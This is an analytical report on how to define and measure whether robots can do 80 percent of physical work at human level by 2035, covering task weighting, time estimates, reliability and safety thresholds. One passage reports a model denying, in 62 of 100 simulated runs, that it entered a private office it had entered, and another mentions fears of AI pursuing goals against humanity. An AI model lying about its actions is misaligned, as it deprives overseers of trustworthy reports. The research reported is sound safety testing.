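# Forecasting whether robots can do 80 percent of physical work at human level by 2035

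## What the question asks and why answers differ

People still do most physical jobs, although robots weld car bodies, carry goods around warehouses and drive paying passengers through several cities. A physical task is one that requires moving, handling or operating something in the physical world, such as washing plates, driving a lorry or turning a patient in bed. Such tasks fill about 46 percent of US working hours, according to El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), a Spanish commentary on a study by the AI company Anthropic. The forecasting question is whether, by 2035, robots will be able to do 80 percent of all physical work as well as people do it. Forecasters who agree about what today's robots can do could still give very different answers, because almost every word of the question has more than one reasonable meaning.

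### What counts as a robot

There is no settled definition of a robot. ITIF's *A Time to Act* (2025), a report from a Washington policy institute, describes robots as physical machines that can be programmed for a variety of tasks and need little or no operator input, but it excludes drones and self-driving vehicles. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, also excludes autonomous cars, along with smart washing machines, according to CSET's *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, which includes driverless taxis. The choice of definition considerably changes the estimate of how much physical work robots can do, because driving is among the work that current machines do best.

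How a robot is controlled matters even more. A pre-programmed factory arm repeats fixed movements, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames. If a frame arrives ten centimetres out of place, an arm without sensors will miss the joint. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, usually while watching through its cameras, so the work still requires human labour. An autonomous robot, which need not look human, senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person controlling its movements. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, assesses only autonomous machines. This excludes the large majority of industrial robots now in service, which are pre-programmed or teleoperated.

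In practice, these kinds mix. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes companies that pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles, which drive themselves part of the time. If one person oversees ten vehicles, most of the driving labour is gone, but if each vehicle needs its own overseer, the labour has only moved abroad. A video may not show whether a robot is acting on its own. 1X's home robot Neo has watered plants on camera, but Rivière and Denain doubt that it did so autonomously.

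Much of the recent optimism rests on robot foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to control robots in many tasks. In one widespread design, the network receives the latest camera images, a written or spoken instruction such as "put the plates in the rack", and the current positions of the robot's joints. It converts all three into lists of numbers and combines them layer by layer, which links the word "plates" to the part of the image where the plates are. It then outputs movement commands, often for about the next second, that specify how far each joint should turn and when the gripper should close. The robot carries out the commands, takes new images and repeats the cycle, so it has a chance to recover when a plate slips. The network learns from recorded examples, many of which come from people operating robots remotely. Training adjusts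 the network's internal numbers until its commands come close to what the person did. Other designs first generate a video of what should happen next and derive the movements from that. For the harder tasks, as Rivière and Denain note, developers still have to add training on the particular task. Few demonstrations show transfer, which means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training.

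### The five parts of the question

Restaurant dishwashing shows how widely interpretations of the question's wording can vary. The worker scrapes plates, loads and unloads a dishwashing machine, scrubs pots by hand, mops the floor and takes out the rubbish.

The meaning of "80 percent" depends on whether a forecaster measures work in tasks, hours or pay. This choice determines task weight, the share of all physical work that one task stands for. Suppose a kitchen worker's eight-hour shift consists of five hours on plates and the dishwashing machine, an hour and a half on pots, an hour on the floor and half an hour on rubbish. A robot that could do everything except the plates would cover 75 percent of the tasks but only 37.5 percent of the hours. The same economy-wide figure could also result from robots doing four-fifths of the work in every kitchen, or from robots doing all of the work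 in many other trades and none in kitchens.

The phrase "all physical work" might cover paid jobs in the United States, paid jobs everywhere, or unpaid housework as well. It is also unclear whether to count work that machines took over long ago. For example, dishwashing machines already do most of the washing, which leaves robots to handle the dishes before and after. A forecaster who counts the machines' share as robot work starts much closer to 80 percent than one who counts only the work people do now.

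The phrase "robots can do" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a robot has loaded a dish rack once for a video, that it loads one every night in the same kitchen, or that it can load one in any kitchen. As Hindustan Times observes, building a robot that does a task once is much easier than building one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, and a greasy kitchen makes the job harder still. The wording also leaves open whether one robot must do the whole job or whether one can handle the plates while another mops.

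Economists usually assess what a technology "can" do with an exposure score, which rates how much of a task or occupation it could perform. Such a score does not predict adoption. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* cites a prominent attempt to identify which US jobs employers could move overseas. That attempt marked roughly a quarter of jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of them still had healthy employment growth. Likewise, a high exposure score for dishwashing would be evidence that a machine could do the work, but only weak evidence about how many restaurants will buy one.

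In dishwashing, for example, "human level" could refer to speed, breakages, how clean the plates are, or all of these, and the human could be an average worker or a very good one. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but can make up some of the difference by working 20 hours a day. A robot at 40 percent of human speed does as much in 20 hours as a person does in eight. But restaurants cannot always use the extra hours, because dirty plates pile up during dinner service and the cooks want them back the same evening. A robot that matches a worker's daily output may therefore still fail at the job.

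Even "by 2035" is ambiguous. It could mean by the first day of the year or the last, and what has to exist by then could be a prototype, a product on sale or a robot working in ordinary restaurants. Those stages can be years apart. Forecasters handle these ambiguities with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. For dishwashing, workable criteria would specify the type of kitchen, the number of shifts, the permitted breakages, the amount of remote help and who judges.

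### Four readings, applied to dishwashing

Many of these choices determine how demanding "can do at human level" is. Four readings of the phrase cover most of the range.

| Reading | When a physical task counts | What that means for dishwashing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | Robots can do it in at least one setting, including one built around the robot | A robot handles standard plates in a dishroom designed for it |
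| Ordinary-workplace | Robots can do it in workplaces made for people, with a typical worker's reliability and daily output | A robot moves into an existing restaurant and keeps up with the work |
| Cost | A robot also does it for no more than a human worker costs | The restaurant spends no more on the robot, repairs and supervision included, than on the worker |
| Use | It counts only to the extent that robots actually do it in the economy | The score is the share of restaurant dishwashing that robots really do |

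Handling plates probably already counts, or comes close, on the purpose-built reading. Rivière and Denain report that by February 2026 a humanoid from the US company Figure had loaded and unloaded a household dishwasher, added detergent and started the wash, at a pace roughly 40 percent slower than a person's. A restaurant that used one size of plate, fixed racks and a conveyor would remove much of the remaining difficulty, just as warehouses have made robotic picking reliable by arranging the building around the robot. Cleaning pots with burnt-on food is less certain to count.

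The same evidence leads to a different answer under the ordinary-workplace reading. Figure's robot handled glasses, bowls and plates but not forks or knives, and the company had not shown it in an unfamiliar kitchen. A robot from another start-up, Physical Intelligence, cleaned a greasy pan, but the company did not claim that the home was new to the robot. Nobody had compared how well these robots handle dried and fresh food, or a nearly full dishwasher and an empty one. Rivière and Denain concluded that no robot could clean a kitchen from start to finish. A busy restaurant is a harder place to work than the homes and laboratories in these demonstrations.

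The standard is stricter still if robots must also cost no more than workers. El Español, citing the Anthropic study, reports that automating the work of welders, cleaners or dishwashers costs between 3.8 and almost six times as much as employing people. At those costs, a restaurant owner would keep the worker even if the robot did the job perfectly. The closest example of regular service in Rivière and Denain's review is a fleet of cleaning robots from Loki Robotics, which had spent six months on campuses and in company buildings and had shown some ability to load a dishwasher. Measured by actual use, then, the share of restaurant dishwashing done by autonomous robots is at or very near zero.

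For the US economy as a whole, the answers differ just as widely between readings. Under the purpose-built reading, the loosest of the four, robots can already do about three-quarters of physical work, mostly in restricted settings. Under the cost reading, Anthropic finds them competitive with people for 0.3 percent of job tasks.

The 0.3 percent is a share of all job tasks, including desk work, so the two figures have different denominators. If the tasks in question are all physical and Anthropic weighted them by working time, the equivalent share of physical work is about 0.7 percent. Robots' share would then have to grow more than a hundredfold to pass the threshold on the cost reading, but by only about six percentage points on the purpose-built reading. In the same study, Anthropic also reports that about 80 percent of job tasks, by working time, are exposed either to robots or to large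 language models, the technology behind chatbots. That total includes a great deal of office work, so it does not show whether robots have reached 80 percent of physical work.

### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of economic growth from AI depend partly on robots, because software alone cannot stock a shelf or repair a roof. The physical work left to humans could limit that growth. In a rough calculation where every product needs its physical tasks in fixed proportions, robots take over tasks filling 80 percent of physical working hours, and the displaced workers all move to the other 20 percent, the same workforce could support at most five times the output, however many robots there were. At 99 percent, the limit would be a hundred times. Real economies could exceed these limits by changing their products and methods to need less human labor, but the last fifth of physical work would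 still matter a great deal. The cost and use readings are the relevant ones for growth, because a robot adds nothing to output if nobody can afford to run it.

Forecasters disagree about how long physical work would lag behind desk work. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* argues that an AI able to do all remote work would need real-time control, spatial reasoning and the ability to keep learning, and that with those skills it could learn to operate most machines. If so, a forecast for robots depends heavily on a forecast for AI in general. However, the argument assumes that suitable hardware exists, and such an AI would not by itself bring the price of a robot below a dishwasher's wage.

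The other use of the question is in judging when AI could keep going without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems, together with the mines, factories, power plants and robots that support them, could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty. Cotra is interested because she fears that AI systems might pursue goals at odds with humanity's and drive people extinct, which the systems could hardly survive if they still needed people to run their power stations.

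80 percent is too low a bar for that purpose. Lee objects that a robot may do 99 percent of a job and still need a person on site for the rest. If the ore comes from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody must be at that mine. Cotra would therefore like to track how many people the AI supply chain still needs, a number that could stay in the millions well after robots had passed 80 percent on the purpose-built reading.

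## Deciding what counts as physical work and measuring it

To say that robots can do 80 percent of physical work, a forecaster needs an estimate of total physical work. That total should stay the same under the purpose-built, ordinary-workplace, cost and use readings, though the share that robots get credit for changes. No statistical agency publishes a total, so forecasters have to build one from labour data that governments collected for other purposes. Reasonable people can arrive at totals that differ by a factor of two or more.

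### What to include

Paid work is the usual starting point, because governments count it carefully and wages give some idea of its value. The case for adding housework and family care is that the work is much the same. Cooking takes similar movements at home and in a restaurant, and when parents hire a nanny, the hours enter the employment statistics although the childcare has not changed. In the American Time Use Survey, people aged 15 and over report roughly two hours of household activities a day and three to four hours of paid work, averaged over all respondents and all days of the week. About 46 percent of paid hours are physical, so housework probably takes at least as much physical working time as all paid jobs together. Including it would about double the total and put a larger share of the hours in private homes, where layouts and belongings vary.

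The detailed data are American, although the phrase "all physical work" suggests the whole world. Roughly a quarter of the world's workers are in farming, according to the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), compared with under 2 percent in the United States. A world total measured in hours would include much planting, weeding and carrying by hand that barely appears in a US total. How much this matters depends on the reading. On the purpose-built reading, one robot that weeds well on a Californian farm would make weeding count everywhere. On the cost reading, it would also have to undercut a labourer who earns a few dollars a day. A US total is more practical for a forecast that somebody must score in 2035, provided that nobody presents the result as a world figure.

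Tasks are a better unit for counting physical work than whole occupations. Counting occupations matches what people usually mean when they say a robot has taken over a job, but it forces a yes or no on jobs that robots can partly do, and the content of a job can change while its title stays the same. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the US shift away from routine work between 1960 and 1998 happened overwhelmingly within occupations, so a count of occupations would have missed most of it.

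Forecasters must also choose between today's mix of work and the mix in 2035. The 2035 mix would reflect the economy at that time, probably with more care for the elderly, but robots will alter that mix. If they take over warehouse work and the staff move into home care, warehouse work will shrink in the statistics and home care will grow. The robots' score would then fall because they had taken over warehouse work. A fixed list of work from 2026 avoids this problem, much as a price index follows a fixed basket of goods.

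Such a list might not go out of date quickly. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) mapped a set of 2013 automation ratings onto work activities twice, first using the links between occupations and activities from 2014 and then those from 2026. The two sets of results correlated at 0.91. Robots could change jobs faster than they changed between 2014 and 2026, so it would be sensible to publish a second score based on the 2035 mix of work.

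Many tasks are only partly physical. "Diagnose and repair a heating system" combines working out what is wrong, which software might do from photographs and error codes, with replacing the part, which is manual work. Counting the whole task as physical overstates the amount of physical work, while leaving it out omits some of the hardest manual work. Splitting the task is more accurate but requires knowing how long each part takes.

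### From a list of tasks to a total

The calculation starts from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 900 occupations and 19,000 task descriptions. A forecaster marks the physical tasks and estimates what share of working time each takes in its occupation, then multiplies that share by the number of workers and their yearly hours. If an occupation has 400,000 workers who each work 1,800 hours a year, and one physical task takes 10 percent of their time, that task contributes 72 million hours. The robots' score is the total hours of the physical tasks they can do, divided by the total hours of all physical tasks.

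Deciding which tasks are physical takes judgement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks cannot be done without a body. The model put 40.7 percent of tasks in this category, including every task of dishwashers and stonemasons. This figure is a share of task descriptions and doesn't measure the hours spent on them.

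Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, used a scale with five levels and weighted the results by estimated labour time:

| Level | Share of US labour time |
|---|---|
| Purely digital work | 48.9% |
| Sensing or moving around, without handling objects | 14.8% |
| Handling objects in controlled surroundings | 16.2% |
| Handling objects in unpredictable surroundings | 19.5% |
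| Fast, coordinated action in which a five-second pause would cause failure | 0.6% |

The physical share is 51.1 percent if walking a patrol route counts as physical work, and 36.3 percent if only handling objects counts. Anthropic's 46 percent lies between the two. The scale puts walking a patrol route at the same level as reading a gauge, although only a mobile robot could take over the patrol and a fixed camera could read the gauge. The ratings also vary somewhat between runs. Three language models rated every item, then reconsidered their disagreements after reading one another's reasoning. When Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ran the whole process three times on 420 tasks, any two runs gave the same physical level about 89 percent of the time.

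No single dataset supplies everything else that the calculation needs.

| Data | What they supply | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| O\*NET | Task descriptions, with workers' ratings of how often they do each task and how important it is | Hours per task |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | US jobs and wages in about 830 occupations | Hours worked; the self-employed, household staff and most farm workers |
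| Occupational Requirements Survey | US employers' reports of lifting, standing, reaching and use of the hands in each job | Figures for single tasks; farms, private households and the self-employed |
| American Time Use Survey | Time spent on housework, care and paid work on one day | Detail about tasks within paid work |
| ILO statistics | Employment by country, including farming and informal work | Task lists and hours per task |

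Employers' reports leave out much physical work because many builders, cleaners and farmers work for themselves or for a household. A total based only on these reports will overrepresent factories, warehouses and hospitals. Household surveys can fill part of the gap, such as the American Community Survey, which samples about 3.5 million households a year and includes the self-employed.

The Occupational Requirements Survey is most useful for checking whether tasks have been correctly marked as physical. If the task ratings imply that an occupation is mostly desk work, but employers report that its staff lift and carry for much of the day, some tasks are probably marked wrongly. The survey cannot supply the hours for each task, because a worker who stands for six hours may do a dozen different tasks in that time.

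Physical work is harder to measure in poorer countries. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga describe an earlier study that used ILO employment data from 48 countries, but its international job classification has less task detail than O\*NET. A forecaster who applied American task lists to farmers in Malawi would count them as operating machinery that most of them do not own. According to the ILO, more than half of the world's workers are in informal employment, and Gao and Huang warn against extending their O\*NET-based results to economies with large informal sectors.

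### Estimating how long tasks take

Estimating how much time workers spend on each task is the least certain step. The O\*NET survey records how often they do each task, on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", but not how long it takes.

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, get around this by assuming that all tasks in an occupation take equally long each time workers do them. They convert the frequency ratings into yearly counts, such as 260 for a daily task, 780 for one done several times a day and 2,080 for an hourly one. They then divide each task's count by the occupation's total to estimate its share of working time. For example, if a cleaner empties the bins twice a day, vacuums once a day and waxes a floor once every five working days, the daily counts are 2, 1 and 0.2. The bins would then get 62.5 percent of the cleaner's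 time, vacuuming 31 percent and waxing 6 percent. These shares are unrealistic for most cleaners, because vacuuming and waxing a floor usually take longer than emptying the bins.

Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by making every non-routine task take twice as long as a routine one. Their original shares still explained 86 percent of the variation in the new ones, but only 56 percent when non-routine tasks took five times as long. They argue that frequency matters more than duration, because their counts run from 1 to 2,080 while durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. But the test allows only two durations, so it treats emptying a bin and waxing a floor as equally long if both are routine. Durations in manual work can also differ by much more than a factor of ten, since scanning an item at a till takes seconds and building a wall takes days.

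Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to estimate the missing durations. They first asked a language model for them directly, but the answers added up to more time than people work. So they asked it an easier question, which of two tasks takes longer to do once, for every pair of tasks within each of 876 occupations. They discarded ties, "can't tell" answers and any choice the model gave a probability below 70 percent. They then used a voting rule to rank the tasks from longest to shortest based on the remaining comparisons.

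A linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution within a set of limits, then calculates how long each task takes. The durations, each multiplied by the task's daily frequency, must add up to seven hours, which leaves an hour of the working day for breaks and for anything O\*NET omits. Each task must also take longer than the one ranked below it by at least a set margin. For the cleaner, half an hour for the bins, four hours for vacuuming and ten for waxing would satisfy both conditions, because (2 × 0.5) + (1 × 4) + (0.2 × 10) = 7. So would one hour, three and a half hours and seven and a half hours. Where several answers fit, the program picks the one with the largest gap between the longest and the shortest task. In 64 percent of occupations no answer fitted, so the researchers dropped ranking conditions, starting with the shortest task, until one did.

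The resulting time shares can differ greatly from a simple count of tasks. Language models could greatly speed up 29 percent of the tasks listed for forest and conservation workers, such as keeping tallies of trees. Those tasks take only about 4 percent of working time, because cutting trees, operating bulldozers and similar work fill most of the day. A forecaster who counts tasks would therefore give too little weight to physical work in such jobs.

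To see how much these estimates could vary, the researchers searched for the set of time shares that differed most from the published one while still meeting the same conditions. The distance between the two sets averaged 1.5 hours across occupations and was about six in the worst case. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences, so 1.5 is roughly equivalent to moving one of the seven hours from one task to another. The same distance spread over many small tasks would involve more hours.

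This range measures ambiguity, not error, because nobody has compared the answers with a record of how workers spent their day. It also depends on the settings. A wider margin between tasks leaves fewer possible answers, and the researchers chose the 70 percent cut-off partly because it made the range smallest.

They also compared their rankings with those of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations: human-resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives. The rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. At 0.50, two rankings put three pairs of tasks in the same order for every pair they reverse. The match was statistically significant in four of the five occupations, and about as close as the match between a typical worker and the group. This is decent support for using the method on office work. But no roofer, nurse or farmhand took part,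 so the size of the error for physical work is unknown. A model that learned largely from text may well estimate the length of a meeting more accurately than the length of a roof repair. The method also doesn't account for people doing two things at once, as when a care worker feeds one patient while watching another.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their time shares with earlier ones that other researchers had obtained by asking a language model directly, and found a correlation of 0.55. This adds little evidence that the shares are accurate, because language models may share misconceptions and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had already used those researchers' time estimates to choose their own cut-off.

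The more important result for a forecaster is that frequency alone is a poor guide to time. Ranking tasks by frequency correlated significantly with ranking them by estimated time in only 131 of the 876 occupations, and the average correlation in those was negative. If Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are right, time shares that assume equal task durations, like those of Bouquet and Sheffi, are badly wrong for many individual tasks. The conflict does not seem to come from the preference for large gaps, because a version that kept time shares as even as possible gave similar overall results. Frequency multiplied by importance, another common shortcut, came closer to the time estimates, with a significant correlation in 575 occupations.

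The cleaner's day suggests that estimating durations is better, but both methods take little effort, so a forecaster can calculate the robots' score with each and treat the difference between the results as a lower limit on the uncertainty. Random errors will largely cancel over thousands of tasks, but consistent ones will distort the total. For instance, if language models underestimate how long repairs take, the total will contain too little of the work that robots do worst.

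A modest amount of fieldwork could improve the measurement considerably, because working time is concentrated in few tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the top 10 percent of tasks, about 850, take up 61 percent of labour. Their figure relies on the equal-duration assumption and includes office work, but it suggests that timing several hundred common tasks would be far more useful than refining the estimates for all 19,000.

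### Splitting tasks into smaller actions

Mixed tasks need to be split into smaller parts. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga use O\*NET's list of more detailed activities to break 18,796 tasks into 23,850 items. In the heating example, they classify diagnosis as purely digital work and repair as handling objects in unpredictable surroundings.

Splitting a task this way can change the score even if no robot improves. Suppose the heating task takes 1,000 hours, including 300 of diagnosis, and the only other physical work is 1,000 hours of moving pallets. Robots can move the pallets but can't do the heating task. If the whole heating task counts as physical, robots do 1,000 of 2,000 hours, or 50 percent. Excluding diagnosis raises that to 1,000 of 1,700, or 59 percent. The 300 hours are an assumption because O\*NET does not report how long the parts of a task take.

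Deciding which parts are physical is also difficult. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga treat a heating diagnosis as digital, yet in their ratings a chiropractor's diagnosis counts as physical handling. This makes some sense because a chiropractor diagnoses partly by touch, but a heating technician often has to open the boiler and measure the pressure before diagnosing the fault.

*Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) splits tasks more finely still. It reduces O\*NET's tasks to 15,989 basic activities, each a verb with an object, and arranges them in family trees under acting on information, acting on physical objects and interacting with others. An assessor can then judge a general activity once and apply the result to its more specific forms, overriding it where necessary. That saves labour, but in physical work there could be many exceptions. For example, "clean a floor"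 would cover both an empty warehouse and a child's bedroom, and a robot that can clean the first may not be able to clean the second.

Gao and Huang used several language models to break O\*NET's detailed activities into single steps. The models wrote out the steps, compared them and voted on them, which produced 15,817 steps for 1,961 activities, about eight for each. In the paper's example, repairing a burst pipe includes taking the call, choosing tools, travelling, calming the customer, finding the leak, cutting out the damaged section, fitting the new one, testing it and collecting payment. Even in the group of activities made up mainly of physical work with tools, 28 percent of the steps were mental.

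It would be wrong to subtract 28 percent from the physical hours on that basis, because the steps have no durations, and deciding where to cut a pipe may take a few seconds of a half-hour job. Nobody watched the work either, and Gao and Huang acknowledge that written steps leave out much of what is hard to describe, such as constant watchfulness and the small adjustments that experienced workers make without thinking. A robot would need to do these things too.

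Splitting tasks into small steps can also overstate what robots can do, by giving them credit for unfinished jobs. A robot that completed ten of the twelve steps in a pipe repair would score 83 percent even if the pipe still leaked. A reasonable rule is to split off part of a task only if someone could do it separately, for example from an office, and to give credit for the remaining physical work only if a robot can finish it.

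### Ten tasks and three scores

Even with a perfect list of physical tasks, the result depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose there are ten tasks, and robots can do eight of them on the ordinary-workplace reading, including sweeping floors and moving pallets. The other two, repairing heating systems and nursing patients, take as many hours as the eight together and pay twice as much per hour. Robots can then do 80 percent of the work if every task counts equally, 50 percent if tasks are weighted by hours, and about 33 percent if they are weighted by total wages.

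| | Number of tasks | Hours per week | Pay per hour | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots can do | 8 | 50 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Robots cannot do | 2 | 50 | $40 | $2,000 |
| Robots' share | 80% | 50% | | 33% |

The same robots reach the 80 percent threshold, get a little over halfway to it, or fall far short, depending on the measure. The count of tasks is the weakest of the three measures because it depends on how finely O\*NET divides the work. If O\*NET had listed nursing as four tasks instead of one, robots would do eight of 13, or 62 percent, with no change in the robots or the jobs.

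Hours are unaffected by relabelling and are closest to the ordinary meaning of "work". Pay is a better guide to economic value, but it partly reflects licensing rules, bargaining power and location. In a pay-weighted world total, an hour of cleaning in Chicago would count for many times as much as an hour of cleaning in Dhaka. For this question, hours should be the main weight, with the other two scores published beside them.

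Measuring work by hours and by pay gives substantially different results. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the tasks language models cannot speed up, most of them manual, make up 43 percent of US labour but only 34 percent of pay. They give every hour in an occupation the same wage, so their estimate reflects pay differences between occupations, such as nursing and cleaning, but not differences in value between tasks within an occupation, such as giving injections and making beds.

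### Signs of a faulty total, and the data needed for 2035

Some errors are easy to detect. The hours assigned to an occupation's tasks should not exceed the hours its workers work. The parts should add up to the stated whole, though even careful work can fail this check. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga put handling work at 31.6 percent of labour time in their text, but the levels in their table sum to 36.3 percent. The tasks credited to robots and the total they are compared with should cover the same country, workers and kind of work. Merging two task descriptions should not change the score, because the work itself has not changed.

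Bouquet and Sheffi removed occupations without adequate task data, which left the equivalent of 83.6 million full-time workers, well short of the whole US workforce. A forecaster should check whether the missing jobs are more physical than the rest.

The most serious error would arise once robots had spread, because labour surveys count only the hours people work. It would distort the use reading most. Suppose physical work takes 100 million hours in 2026, and by 2035 robots have taken over 60 million of them and could do another 10 million. The robots' share is then 70 percent on the ordinary-workplace reading and 60 percent on the use reading. A survey of workers would record only the 40 million hours that people still do, so the shares would appear to be 25 percent and zero. The total therefore has to include robot output, measured as the hours people would have needed to produce it.

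A fair reading in 2035 would need data that nobody yet collects in full:

- a fixed list of physical tasks from 2026, with the hours for each and a written rule for mixed tasks
- timed observations of several hundred common physical tasks, in building, farming, cleaning, repair and care as well as in factories
- the hours of self-employed, household and farm workers, by task
- the work that robots do, converted into human hours, with the time of remote operators and on-site helpers recorded separately
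- time-use diaries that distinguish between household tasks, if the forecast includes unpaid work
- task surveys of farmers and informal workers in poorer countries, if it covers the world

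## Deciding what "human level" requires

A forecaster needs a pass mark for each physical task on the list. The phrase "human level" does not set one, because people differ and robots have different strengths and weaknesses from people. A robot may be slower than a worker but able to work through the night, and it may fail in ways that no worker would. The pass mark matters most on the ordinary-workplace and cost readings. It can be looser on the purpose-built reading, and it is hardly needed on the use reading, since employers decide for themselves what is good enough.

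### Success rate and quality

A success rate means little unless you know how much work each success covers. Suppose a job has 50 steps, the robot cannot correct its mistakes, and failures at different steps are independent. The chance of finishing the job is then the success rate per step raised to the 50th power. The last column below gives how many consecutive successes would show, with 95 percent confidence, that a robot's true success rate is at least the one in the first column.

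| Success rate | 50-step jobs finished at that rate per step | Attempts needed to show the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | about 30,000 |

A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better. If it fails at 1 percent of steps but corrects nine in ten of those failures, errors remain at only 0.1 percent of steps and it finishes 95 percent of jobs. People also correct mistakes as they work, so a test should count finished jobs and ignore slips that the robot corrects.

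Requiring a robot to complete 95 percent of its jobs would be reasonable for folding towels, because someone can refold the few it gets wrong. For lifting patients, the same threshold would allow five failed lifts in every hundred. Rivière and Denain require a success rate above 99 percent for warehouse picking, but they do not require their robot cook to be as reliable as an average person.

Even a 99 percent success rate was often too low in warehouses. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an industry analysis, describes early picking robots that needed a person after about 40 percent of failures. That person had to stop the line, and recovery took about six minutes on average. At 99 percent success, 600 picks include six failures, two or three of which need a person, so the line stops for about 14 minutes. That is a heavy loss if 600 picks are an hour's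 work. At 99.99 percent, the line stops for an average of about nine seconds per 600 picks.

The fairest threshold is the failure rate of people in the same job, with irreversible errors counted separately. Many competent workers in some trades would fall short of a fixed success rate such as 99.9 percent, while dangerous robots in other trades would meet it.

The threshold for quality can also be set at different levels. Rivière and Denain accept a kitchen that is visibly clean but not spotless, and folded laundry that an average person would find satisfactory. That standard is reasonable for a home, but robots could meet it with work that a hotel might reject. For paid work, the employer's inspection standard is better, and many trades already have one in building codes or hygiene rules. Where there is no written standard, as with a haircut, judges can compare results without knowing whether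 a person or a robot produced them.

### Speed, hours and human help

A rule based on speed would exclude most current robots, but one based on daily output would let long hours offset slow work. A robot that takes three times as long as a person but works 20 hours a day does as much as the person would in 6.7 hours, or 83 percent of an eight-hour day.

| Time per job, compared with a person | Share of a person's daily output, working 8 hours | Working 20 hours |
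|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times as long | 40% | 100% |
| 3 times | 33% | 83% |
| 5 times | 20% | 50% |
| 10 times | 10% | 25% |

Whether a robot matches human output also depends on the period measured. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed produces less than a person does in an eight-hour day. Over a week, though, it produces 117 percent of the person's output, because it works seven days and the person works five. At a tenth of human speed, it produces only 35 percent of the person's weekly output.

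Twenty hours a day is optimistic for some robots. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, according to Rivière and Denain, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20. A legged robot that ran for two hours and then charged for one would work 16 hours a day. At a third of human speed, its output would fall to 67 percent of a person's.

The strictest rule on human help would allow none, which would exclude Vulcan, an Amazon warehouse arm that calls a person when it meets one of the rare items it cannot handle. With no rule at all, a teleoperated machine would pass. A better rule would limit help to a share of the labour the robot replaces. If a robot attempts 40 jobs a day, fails at 5 percent of them and leaves a person 15 minutes of work each time, the help comes to half an hour, or about 6 percent of an eight-hour shift.

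Mature factory automation does better than that. Knuhtsen and colleagues report one technician for every 12 to 20 pre-programmed robots, and estimate that 50 such robots might do the work of 200 labourers. On those figures, technicians' time is 1 to 2 percent of the labour replaced. A limit of 5 percent would be fairly generous, which seems right for robots working in places not designed for them. The count should include people who monitor the robots without controlling them, as well as remote operators. Loki Robotics, for example, reports that its cleaning robots needed teleoperation in many unusual situations, so a record of their shifts alone would make them look more independent than they were.

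### Unfamiliar settings and safety

After some instruction, new employees can usually work in a building and with tools they have never seen before. Most robot demonstrations would pass a test that used the same objects and room as in training, but passing would show little about this ability. Several of Rivière and Denain's tasks require more. A robot that inserts keys must handle keys it did not train on, and a robot that builds furniture must not have trained on the piece it assembles. Their robot cook has to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no system had attempted when they wrote.

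If "human level" means performance in ordinary workplaces, the test needs unfamiliar buildings as well as unfamiliar objects, but it should allow some practice on site, because workers get that too. Laurente-Ticong describes a test with this structure in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave language models five practice runs per task with a simulated humanoid, then changed the room layout and lighting. Its scores are unsuitable as a pass mark because unfinished jobs earn partial credit. The leading model scored 71 out of 100 but completed only 61 of its 100 attempts.

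Safety thresholds depend on whether people are nearby. Pre-programmed factory arms are strong and do not adapt when somebody gets in their way, so factories put them in cages with emergency stops. Caging them is acceptable under the purpose-built reading of "human level". In an ordinary workplace, a robot should cause no more harm than a worker doing the same job, since human workers would also fail a standard of zero injuries.

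Written questions are a poor test of whether a robot will act safely. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the text versions, but in the simulations the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these results don't estimate how often a household robot would fail. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had, so testers should rely on separate cameras and sensors instead of a robot's own account.

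Serious accidents are too rare for short trials to measure. If workers in some job cause one serious injury per 100,000 hours, robots would have to work about 300,000 hours without causing one to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are at least as safe. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would need five months to work that long. Safety evidence will therefore have to come mainly from robots already in service.

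### Which worker, which robot and which workplace

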